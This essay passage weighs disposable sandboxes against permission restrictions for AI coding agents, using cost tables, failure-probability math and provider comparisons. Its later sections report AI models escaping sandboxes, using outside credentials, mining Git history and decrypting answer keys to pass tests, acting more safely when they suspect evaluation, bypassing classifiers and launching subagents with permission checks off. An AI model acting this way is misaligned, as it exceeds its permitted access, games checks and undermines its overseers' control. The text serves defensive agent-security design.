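Restriction needs little extra computing, but it takes more of people's time. Somebody has to write the rules and update them when the work changes, for example when a project starts downloading packages from a new site. Some of the most valuable rules take the least effort. The developer can remove the live database credential from the shop's project in a few minutes, and only has to do it once. Writing a policy for every task, like PORTICO's contracts, takes much more work.

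Rules also block legitimate work, sometimes in confusing ways. *What you need to know about Lambda MicroVMs* (2026) reports that AWS's new machines by default block all outgoing traffic that uses UDP, a simple way of sending short messages across a network. Containers inside the machine use UDP to look up the addresses of websites, so they can't find any site by name until the developer applies a fix. A developer who doesn't know about the rule is likely to think the network is broken.

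Blocked work can be expensive. In one of PORTICO's tests, the agent finished about ten fewer tasks per hundred than it did with a simpler list of permissions. If a developer had to spend ten minutes fixing each of those, at $60 an hour, a team running 100 tasks a day would lose $100 daily. The tasks in that test needed extra files unusually often, so fewer would probably be blocked in an ordinary workload.

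### A hundred tasks a day

Suppose a team runs 100 tasks like the tax bug every day and is choosing between a fresh machine for each task and approval prompts on the developers' own laptops. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- Each task takes ten minutes, plus three minutes of setup on a fresh machine.
- The fresh machine is the one in the price table, at AWS's rates, and starts from a 2 GB snapshot.
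- A developer's time costs $60 an hour, or $1 a minute.
- An agent on a laptop asks for approval ten times per task, and the developer spends ten seconds on each prompt.

Ten prompts is a plausible guess. Choi and colleagues' agent averaged between 7 and 36.9 rounds per problem, depending on the problem set. Each round generally included a tool call, but many calls only read files and wouldn't need approval.

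| Arrangement | Machine, per day | Developers' time, per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh machine, nobody waits for the setup | $6 | $0 | $6 |
| Fresh machine, a developer waits for each setup | $6 | $300 | $306 |
| Approval prompts | $0 | $167 | $167 |
| Approval prompts, with 84% fewer because of a sandbox | $0 | $27 | $27 |

The fresh machine is the cheapest arrangement unless a person waits for it, which makes it the most expensive. Doubling AWS's prices would add only $6 a day. Cutting the developer's pay to $20 an hour would reduce the cost of the prompts to $56, still far more than the machines cost.

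The comparison comes down to seconds of human time. Let *k* be the number of prompts per task, *s* the seconds a developer spends on each, and *w* the seconds they wait for a fresh machine. A machine costs 5.8 cents per task, the same as 3.5 seconds of the developer's time, so rebuilding is cheaper whenever

*ks* > *w* + 3.5

With ten prompts of ten seconds each, *ks* is 100, so rebuilding is cheaper as long as the developer waits less than about 97 seconds per task. A team that queues its tasks overnight easily meets that condition, but a developer who starts one task at a time and watches the setup finish does not. Automatic approval changes the comparison again, because if a classifier left a person as few requests as OpenAI's auto-review does, the prompts would cost less than a dollar a day, plus the fee for running the classifier.

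The calculation leaves out the cost of having the model reread the project on each new machine. It also compares only costs, and the two approaches don't protect against the same things.

### Fly.io's case for lasting machines

People who favor disposable environments disagree about how often to discard them. In January 2026, in *Code And Let Live*, Kurt Mackey of Fly.io wrote that "ephemeral sandboxes are obsolete". He objects to destroying the machine after every job. He wants each agent to have a lasting computer with a durable disk, and he would repair any damage by restoring a checkpoint, which took about a second in his demonstration. His agents can still do anything on their own machines.

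Mackey's first complaint about disposable environments is that agents have to repeat the setup. Developers don't build a new workspace for every change, and he sees no reason to make an agent do so. He says the industry is spending tens of millions of dollars on saving and restoring short-lived sandboxes, which a lasting machine would avoid.

He also dislikes time limits. He estimates that 99% of sandboxed runs probably finish within 15 minutes, so most users would never notice a limit, but some jobs spend a long time waiting for other services. He had an agent write a documentation site by testing Fly.io's API one example at a time, and he thinks such work can exceed what a typical sandbox allows.

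A lasting machine can also run the finished program. Mackey had Claude write software to manage his children's devices and left it running for a month on the Sprite where Claude built it. Claude can change the program whenever he asks. In a related product, Phoenix.new, the agent reads the error logs of the app it wrote and starts fixing bugs as users run into them.

The most important complaint for safety is that short-lived sandboxes keep no data, so some teams set up databases and storage outside them for their agents to use. Mackey calls this "gross" because it's extra work. It also puts the data where a machine checkpoint can't restore it. If an agent ruins a test database on its own disk, the operator can roll back the machine, but a database on a cloud service needs a separate backup. A team that deletes its machines very often may therefore end up with more external data to protect.

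Fly.io has a financial stake in this argument. Mackey admits he is selling something but says this doesn't make him wrong. In a later post, *Turn And Face The Strange*, the company announced that it had raised more money, would focus on Sprites and had hired Scott Johnston, a former head of Docker, as chief executive. It also conceded that many agent companies were still using its older machines months after Sprites came out, and blamed missing features, such as the ability to copy a prepared machine many times. So at least some customers didn't find lasting machines enough of an improvement to switch.

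### The case for a fresh machine

A machine that lasts for months can accumulate old keys, poisoned notes and hidden malware. A key that the agent needed on Monday may still be in a forgotten file on Thursday, when the agent reads a malicious README. With a fresh machine, the operator doesn't have to find these leftovers, provided the new machine doesn't load them from somewhere else.

Fresh machines also make results easier to trust. Suppose the tax fix works only because the agent installed a package three weeks ago for another job. The tests pass on the old machine, but the fix fails on the shop's server. On a fresh machine built from the project's recorded setup, the tests would have failed immediately because the package was missing.

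*Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), the slides for a talk on Firecracker, lists "immutable, time-limited machines" among the lessons of running it at Amazon. According to the slides, common tools for installing Linux software are non-deterministic, so the same instructions can leave two machines slightly different. This is a reason to copy one tested image rather than repeat the installation on every fresh machine.

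AWS makes the same case to customers who scan suspicious code, promising "no residual state between scans". In its guide, AWS also recommends a fresh environment for each run when developers train or evaluate agents, because leftovers from one run could affect the next. But AWS also sells machines that save their state, for people who want to return to their work after a break. These customers have different needs, so neither Mackey's argument nor the opposite one fits all of them.

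Copying a prepared machine could settle much of the dispute. Fly.io's new storage system lets a customer set up one Sprite as a template and clone it as often as needed, so each task would get a clean machine with its software already installed. This removes most of the repeated setup that Mackey complains about, but somebody has to keep the template up to date and free of secrets.

### How far providers had moved by September 2026

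*Everyone says computers now*, Fly.io's survey of its competitors, reports that the industry had largely come to favor saving agents' files. Fly.io benefits from that conclusion, but the other companies' documents support it. E2B kept paused sandboxes for up to 30 days while the feature was in beta, according to its *Sandbox persistence*, and now keeps them indefinitely. Vercel raised its session limit on paid plans from five hours in March 2026 to 24 hours by June. AWS (2026) introduced its MicroVMs that month, advertising that customers no longer had to choose between isolation, speed and saved state.

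The limits still vary widely. The entries for Modal and Sprites, and for Vercel's saved machines, come from Fly.io's survey.

| Provider | Longest run without a pause | How long a saved machine lasts |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Lambda MicroVMs | 8 hours | Until 8 hours after it first started |
| E2B | 1 hour on the free plan, 24 hours on the standard paid plan | No limit |
| Vercel | 45 minutes on the free plan, 24 hours on paid plans | 30 days after its last use, unless the customer changes this |
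| Modal | Fly.io found no stated limit | 7 days with its memory, 30 days by default for files alone |
| Fly.io Sprites | No limit | No limit |

AWS counts suspended time toward its eight-hour limit, so a machine suspended in the evening will be gone by morning. E2B and Vercel reset their time limits whenever a machine pauses and resumes, so a sandbox can last much longer than a single run.

A Sprite has 100 GB of disk space, while E2B includes 10 GB on its free plan and at least 20 GB on its paid ones. Blaxel, another provider, keeps files in memory by default, which is fast but limits them to about half of the machine's memory.

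Pausing and resuming also take time. E2B takes about four seconds per gigabyte of memory to pause a machine, so a 16 GB machine takes about a minute. Resuming takes about a second on E2B and can take under 25 milliseconds on Blaxel. That difference hardly matters for an agent that wakes once and works for twenty minutes, but an agent that wakes a thousand times a day for tiny jobs would spend nearly 17 minutes of that day waiting if each resume took a second.

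Lasting machines also cost money when their owners forget them. AWS describes a developer who uses a machine for two and a half hours of an eight-hour day. If the machine is suspended the rest of the time, the bill is $12.41 a month. At the same rates, leaving it running all day would cost about $25. Automatic suspension is meant to prevent this, but it can fail. In a forum thread titled *My sprites bill ended up much larger than I expected*, a Fly.io customer tolerated several stuck machines because they seemed cheap, then received a large bill and canceled the service. Someone who replied suspected that the stuck machines had been holding gigabytes of memory. Customers also pay a low rate for stored data even while a Sprite sleeps, as *Cheaper Sprites Storage* explains.

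### Why cheaper checkpoints don't reduce outside damage

With fast checkpoints, an agent's local mistakes waste less time and work, because the operator can restore quickly and save often. DeltaBox restores an agent's files and programs in a few milliseconds, so there is little left to gain from faster restores.

In the invented figures for expected loss, a disposable environment already reduces the cost of a deleted workspace to 4 cents per task. A perfect, instant, free checkpoint would save only those 4 cents. The expected loss would still be $20 per task, because the leaked customer file and the deleted cloud database are outside the machine.

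Willison writes that if an agent runs without approval prompts in a robust sandbox, the worst outcome is that the user has to throw the sandbox away. This is true only if the sandbox holds no useful keys or private data, or can't send them anywhere.

Restoring a machine can break its connections to outside services. Fly.io points out that Modal restores a saved sandbox by creating a new one with a new identity. If the agent had told a payment company to send notifications to the old sandbox, the restored agent would never receive them.

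Mackey's own project illustrates that a checkpoint can restore only the Sprite, not anything the agent changed outside it. Device-management software can usually lock or erase devices remotely. If an agent mistakenly sent an erase command to a child's phone, Mackey could restore the Sprite in about a second, but the phone would still be blank.

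## Which approach holds up better as agents grow more capable?

Both approaches become harder to apply as agents grow more capable. More capable agents find actions that the rule writers didn't foresee, and people give them wider access because they are more useful. They work for longer, so they need to keep more of their state. They also get better at attacking the boundary that both approaches depend on.

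Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic and concerns Claude Mythos, its most capable line of models. Claude Fable is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Actions that nobody foresaw

Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's Git history for the answers to a coding test, and identify the benchmark they were running on so they could decrypt its answer key.

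Most file rules would have allowed the agent to search the Git history, because a coding agent needs the repository and the history usually comes with it. A disposable machine would not have helped either, because the agent damaged nothing and the copied answers would have left the machine in the agent's results. The simplest fix is to give the agent a copy of the code without the history. This restriction is easy to apply, but someone has to think of it first.

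Disposable environments work better when an agent does something unexpected and destructive. If a cleanup script erases a system directory, the operator can recover without having predicted it. Restrictions can also handle unexpected actions if they remove access altogether, for example by keeping the live database's credential away from the agent. Greater capability therefore weakens lists of forbidden actions most, because they block only what someone predicted.

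### Fewer attempts to leave the sandbox

A more capable agent isn't necessarily more inclined to break out. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

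Mythos 5.2 is also a stronger model. It rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results (METR, 2026).

The main caveat is that the model may have behaved well because it suspected a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped one of its choices, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cited in cheema, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema objects that Anthropic published little about how this awareness changed the model's behavior,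 or even in which direction.

One small experiment suggests that the effect could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of taking a shortcut from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also measured cheating rather than sandbox-breaking. But if suspicion had lowered the sandbox figure by the same factor, the true rate would be about 15%, still well below 39%, so the improvement is probably real even if the tests exaggerate it.

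It may not continue, though. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that a model's relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

### Wider access can cancel the gain

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal company service. By the time of writing, it gave such access routinely, and its developers were more productive as a result. It expects the pressure to grant this kind of access to continue, because the more work an agent can do, the more a company loses by not using it.

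A lower failure rate reduces expected loss only if the possible damage grows by a smaller factor than the rate falls. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is a factor of about 13, so if people respond by giving the newer model access to systems worth 20 times as much, the expected loss goes up. Moving an agent from one project folder to a company's live services could easily have that effect.

Disposable environments do nothing to limit the damage from this kind of growth, because the new access is mostly to systems outside the agent's machine. Restricting the agent can limit the damage, but only by withholding some of the access that makes the agent useful.

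In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely because it judged the model's blast radius too high. It still used the model heavily for its own coding and data generation, and let certain customers try it in a limited preview. The company expected to release similarly capable models more widely as "defenders harden critical systems", which suggests that it was worried about damage to other people's computers. Running the model on throwaway machines would not have removed that risk.

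The restriction soon became narrower. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, Fable 5.1 went on general release in September with the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model the company had released. Classifiers blocked the riskiest requests, and Anthropic limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. In early tests of Fable 5.2 two months later, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests, though it says the safeguards are just as robust. This is one company's experience, but it fits the worry that restrictions on useful models tend to loosen. It also shows that a company can loosen them selectively, replacing a ban on the whole model with limits on particular uses.

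### Why fresh machines don't lower the chance of a failure

Let *p* be the probability that one run causes some harm outside the machine. If runs are independent, the chance that *N* runs all avoid it is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

For a team that runs 100 tasks a day, the columns below correspond to one day, ten days and 100 days.

| Chance of failure per run | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
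|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

Giving every run a fresh machine changes neither *p* nor *N*. Damage inside the machine becomes easy to repair, but a leak from a fresh machine is as bad as a leak from an old one. Removing the agent's access to a system brings *p* for that system close to zero, so *N* matters much less.

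A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives an unusually high value for *p*. The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. That is a rate of 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 36%. At 21%, the chance of at least one such failure in ten runs is about 90%.

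AISI had deliberately left internet access on and ran the test without the safeguards of generally released models, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary coding. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

Real runs aren't fully independent. In the Gray Swan tests of prompt injection, the success rate was 0.1% per attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 9.5%, but the measured figure was 5–6%, even though the attackers could adapt. Rounding the 0.1% may explain some of the gap. The rest suggests that attacks on some targets fail however often they are repeated, while other targets are easier to compromise.

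### When splitting a long run helps

Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, or write it in a form a computer can check. An operator might hope to make such a long job safer by dividing it among short-lived machines.

Suppose harmful actions occur at a constant rate *λ* per hour. The chance of getting through *T* hours without one is *e*^(−*λT*). If the operator splits the job into *n* equal runs, each run succeeds with probability *e*^(−*λT*/*n*), and the chance that all of them succeed is

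(*e*^(−*λT*/*n*))^*n* = *e*^(−*λT*)

The number of runs doesn't affect the overall chance of a failure. At a rate of one failure per thousand hours, that chance is about 3% for the 30-hour job, whether the agent uses one machine or thirty.

The result changes if the danger grows with the age of the machine. An intruder may need time to explore it, install tools and collect passwords. Suppose the rate starts at zero and rises steadily, so that after *t* hours it is *at*. Over one long run, the expected number of failures is *aT*²/2. Over *n* short runs, it is

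*n* × *a*(*T*/*n*)²/2 = *aT*²/(2*n*)

Thirty resets now reduce the expected number of failures thirtyfold. With *a* = 0.0002, the chance of at least one failure falls from 8.6% to 0.3%. Resets therefore help against attacks that build up over time, as long as each reset removes the intruder's progress.

### Self-cleansing servers

Arun Sood's group at George Mason University used this idea to build a defense for web servers called Self-Cleansing Intrusion Tolerance (SCIT). *SCIT Based Moving Target Defense Reduces and Shifts Attack Surface*, by Nagarajan and Sood, describes how the system runs several virtual copies of a server. After a copy has been online for a set time, the system takes it down, destroys it and loads a clean image while another copy takes over. It does this on schedule, whether or not anyone has noticed a break-in. A version that Sood (2010) presented cleaned the server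 every minute.

The group aimed to limit losses because it thought preventing every break-in was impractical. Nagarajan and Sood cite an industry report in which intruders went undiscovered for more than 34 days on average.

In a small experiment, replacing a server took 44 seconds. If this happened while an attacker was trying passwords from a list, the attacker had to find the new copy and restart the list, which took another 166 seconds. The experiment used ready-made attacks on known flaws, so it didn't count the time to develop an attack. A password the attacker had already guessed would presumably still work on the new copy.

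Nagarajan and Sood also found that servers become less secure with ordinary use. Scans of a test server found six new security issues after four hours and 68 after 32 days, including files that the wrong users could change. The test ran on one Windows Vista computer that was not set up like a real server, but the result supports the case against long-lived machines.

Frequent resets are especially useful against slow theft. In *New intrusion tolerance software fortifies server secrurity* (2008), Sood argued that intruders steal data slowly because a sudden surge in traffic would give them away. If they can safely take one megabyte a minute, they could take about 49 gigabytes over 34 days. Replacing the server every minute would limit them to at most one megabyte per break-in. That would protect a large customer database fairly well, but not a cloud credential, which is far smaller than a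 megabyte.

A reset also restores any flaw in the clean image. Nagarajan and Sood therefore tested a variant that alternates between two different web server programs, so an attack that worked on one copy may fail on the next. Resetting an AI agent's machine has a similar weakness, because the same model will probably follow the same planted instruction again.

### Longer tasks and faster attacks

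SCIT's operator needs to know how long each server stays exposed and how long the longest transaction takes, according to Sood's slides, but doesn't need to know which attacks to expect. A web server usually answers a request within seconds, so the system can replace it every minute without interrupting anyone.

An agent's task may last for hours, and a reset is useful only if it comes after the agent finishes a piece of work but before an intruder finishes an attack. As models grow more capable, this window shrinks, because agents take on longer tasks and attackers who use the models need less time. Some harm already happens too quickly for a reset to prevent, as when the agent at PocketOS deleted the live database with a single request.

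In September 2026, AWS, E2B and Vercel all limited how long a machine could run without a pause to less than the 30 hours the proof took. An operator can keep one machine for the whole task, as supporters of lasting machines prefer, or move the agent's files and notes to a new machine every few hours. But moving everything would also move any malware or planted instructions, so the reset would achieve little.

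A safer compromise is to divide the task into stages and carry over only work that something outside the machine has checked. This works well for a mathematical proof, because a proof-checking program can verify each part before the next machine uses it. It works less well for the tax bug, because tests can show that the new code calculates the right tax on sample orders but may miss a hidden line that sends customer data elsewhere.

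### The wall that both approaches need

An agent that can break through the boundary around its environment threatens both approaches.

Models are getting better at finding and using software flaws. In Anthropic's tests on a browser component with a built-in sandbox, every model could trigger the known flaws, but only models from Claude Opus 4.6 onward made any progress in turning them into building blocks for an attack inside the sandbox. Anthropic treats escaping the sandbox as a separate, harder step. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four known incidents in which Claude models left misconfigured sandboxes and gained unauthorized access to real systems.

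Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, but the search is weak evidence of how often a model gets out when its sandbox has a gap. An automated first pass found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of the transcripts, and those signs could be as slight as a web address.

Defenders can use the same abilities to strengthen isolation software. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Anthropic that each round of work with a newer Claude model had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". Widely used isolation software should benefit in the same way if its developers look for flaws with the best models and users install the fixes quickly. A proxy that a company writes for its own use, like the one that failed in Cowork, gets much less attention.

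Some restrictions still work after an agent escapes its environment onto the host. A token limited to the test database stays limited, though the agent may find a broader token on the host. Disposability offers less protection after an escape. The provider can rebuild the host, but if the host also runs other customers' machines, their data may already have leaked.

### Many agents at once

A company that runs many agents at once increases *N* quickly. Anthropic's monitoring found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching subagents (agents that work for another agent) with permission checks turned off. Together these cases made up less than 0.01% of the model's monitored replies, and the agents were trying to finish the user's task. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a company whose agents produced 100,000 replies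 a day would have about ten such cases daily.

Many agents can also fail at once. The malicious prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise worked almost every time, so if a hundred agents received it, nearly all would probably obey. If those agents had separate disposable machines, they couldn't damage one another's files directly, but each could still send out whatever data it held. An operator who clones one prepared machine for all hundred agents would also copy any malware on it to every clone.

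Dividing up access works better than rebuilding machines. Suppose 100 agents work with a customer file whose leak would cost $200,000, and each has an independent 0.1% chance per day of leaking everything it can read. If each can read the whole file, the chance of at least one leak is 9.5%, and the expected loss is about $19,000 a day. If each can read only a hundredth of the file, and the cost is proportional to the share that leaks, the expected loss is $200 a day. Rebuilding the machines would change neither figure. If agents tended to fail together, the worst day would be worse, but the average loss with divided access would still be $200.

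However, the agents must not be able to combine their access. If an agent that can read customer data can message another that has network access, together they can leak the data. Anthropic points out that a subagent can protect the main agent by reading untrusted text and passing on only structured facts. But if the main agent trusts the subagent's reports more than ordinary tool results, it will be more likely to follow a planted instruction that gets through.

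Human approval doesn't scale well either. At ten prompts per task and ten seconds per prompt, one person working for eight hours straight could handle 288 tasks, and would probably stop reading carefully long before the end. Disposable machines and fixed access restrictions aren't limited by a reviewer's time.

### The best case for each approach

Disposable environments seem to work best when a task needs nothing from outside and its result is easy to check. An agent formalizing a proof needs mathematical texts and software, but no customer data or live credentials. It can have full rights on a throwaway machine with no network, and a proof checker can reject a bad proof. A more capable agent finishes more of this work without adding much risk, as long as the isolation holds. Developers can make other tasks more like this by using copies or fake data instead of real data. For example, the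 agent could fix the tax bug using invented orders, and Anthropic advises people to try untrusted tools on fake data first.

An agent that looks after the live shop is a much better case for restriction. It has to restart servers, correct orders and refund customers, none of which happens on a machine the operator can throw away. The operator can let it refund up to $12 per order and give it no way to delete the database. If the payment and database services enforce these limits correctly, they hold however many times the agent runs and however capable it is. The agent could still make thousands of wrong $12 refunds, so the operator would also need to limit the daily total.

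Anthropic now routinely gives agents enough access to take down an internal service, which is closer to the access needed for looking after the shop than for formalizing a proof. If other companies do the same, rebuilding the environment will not repair a growing share of the damage that agents could do.
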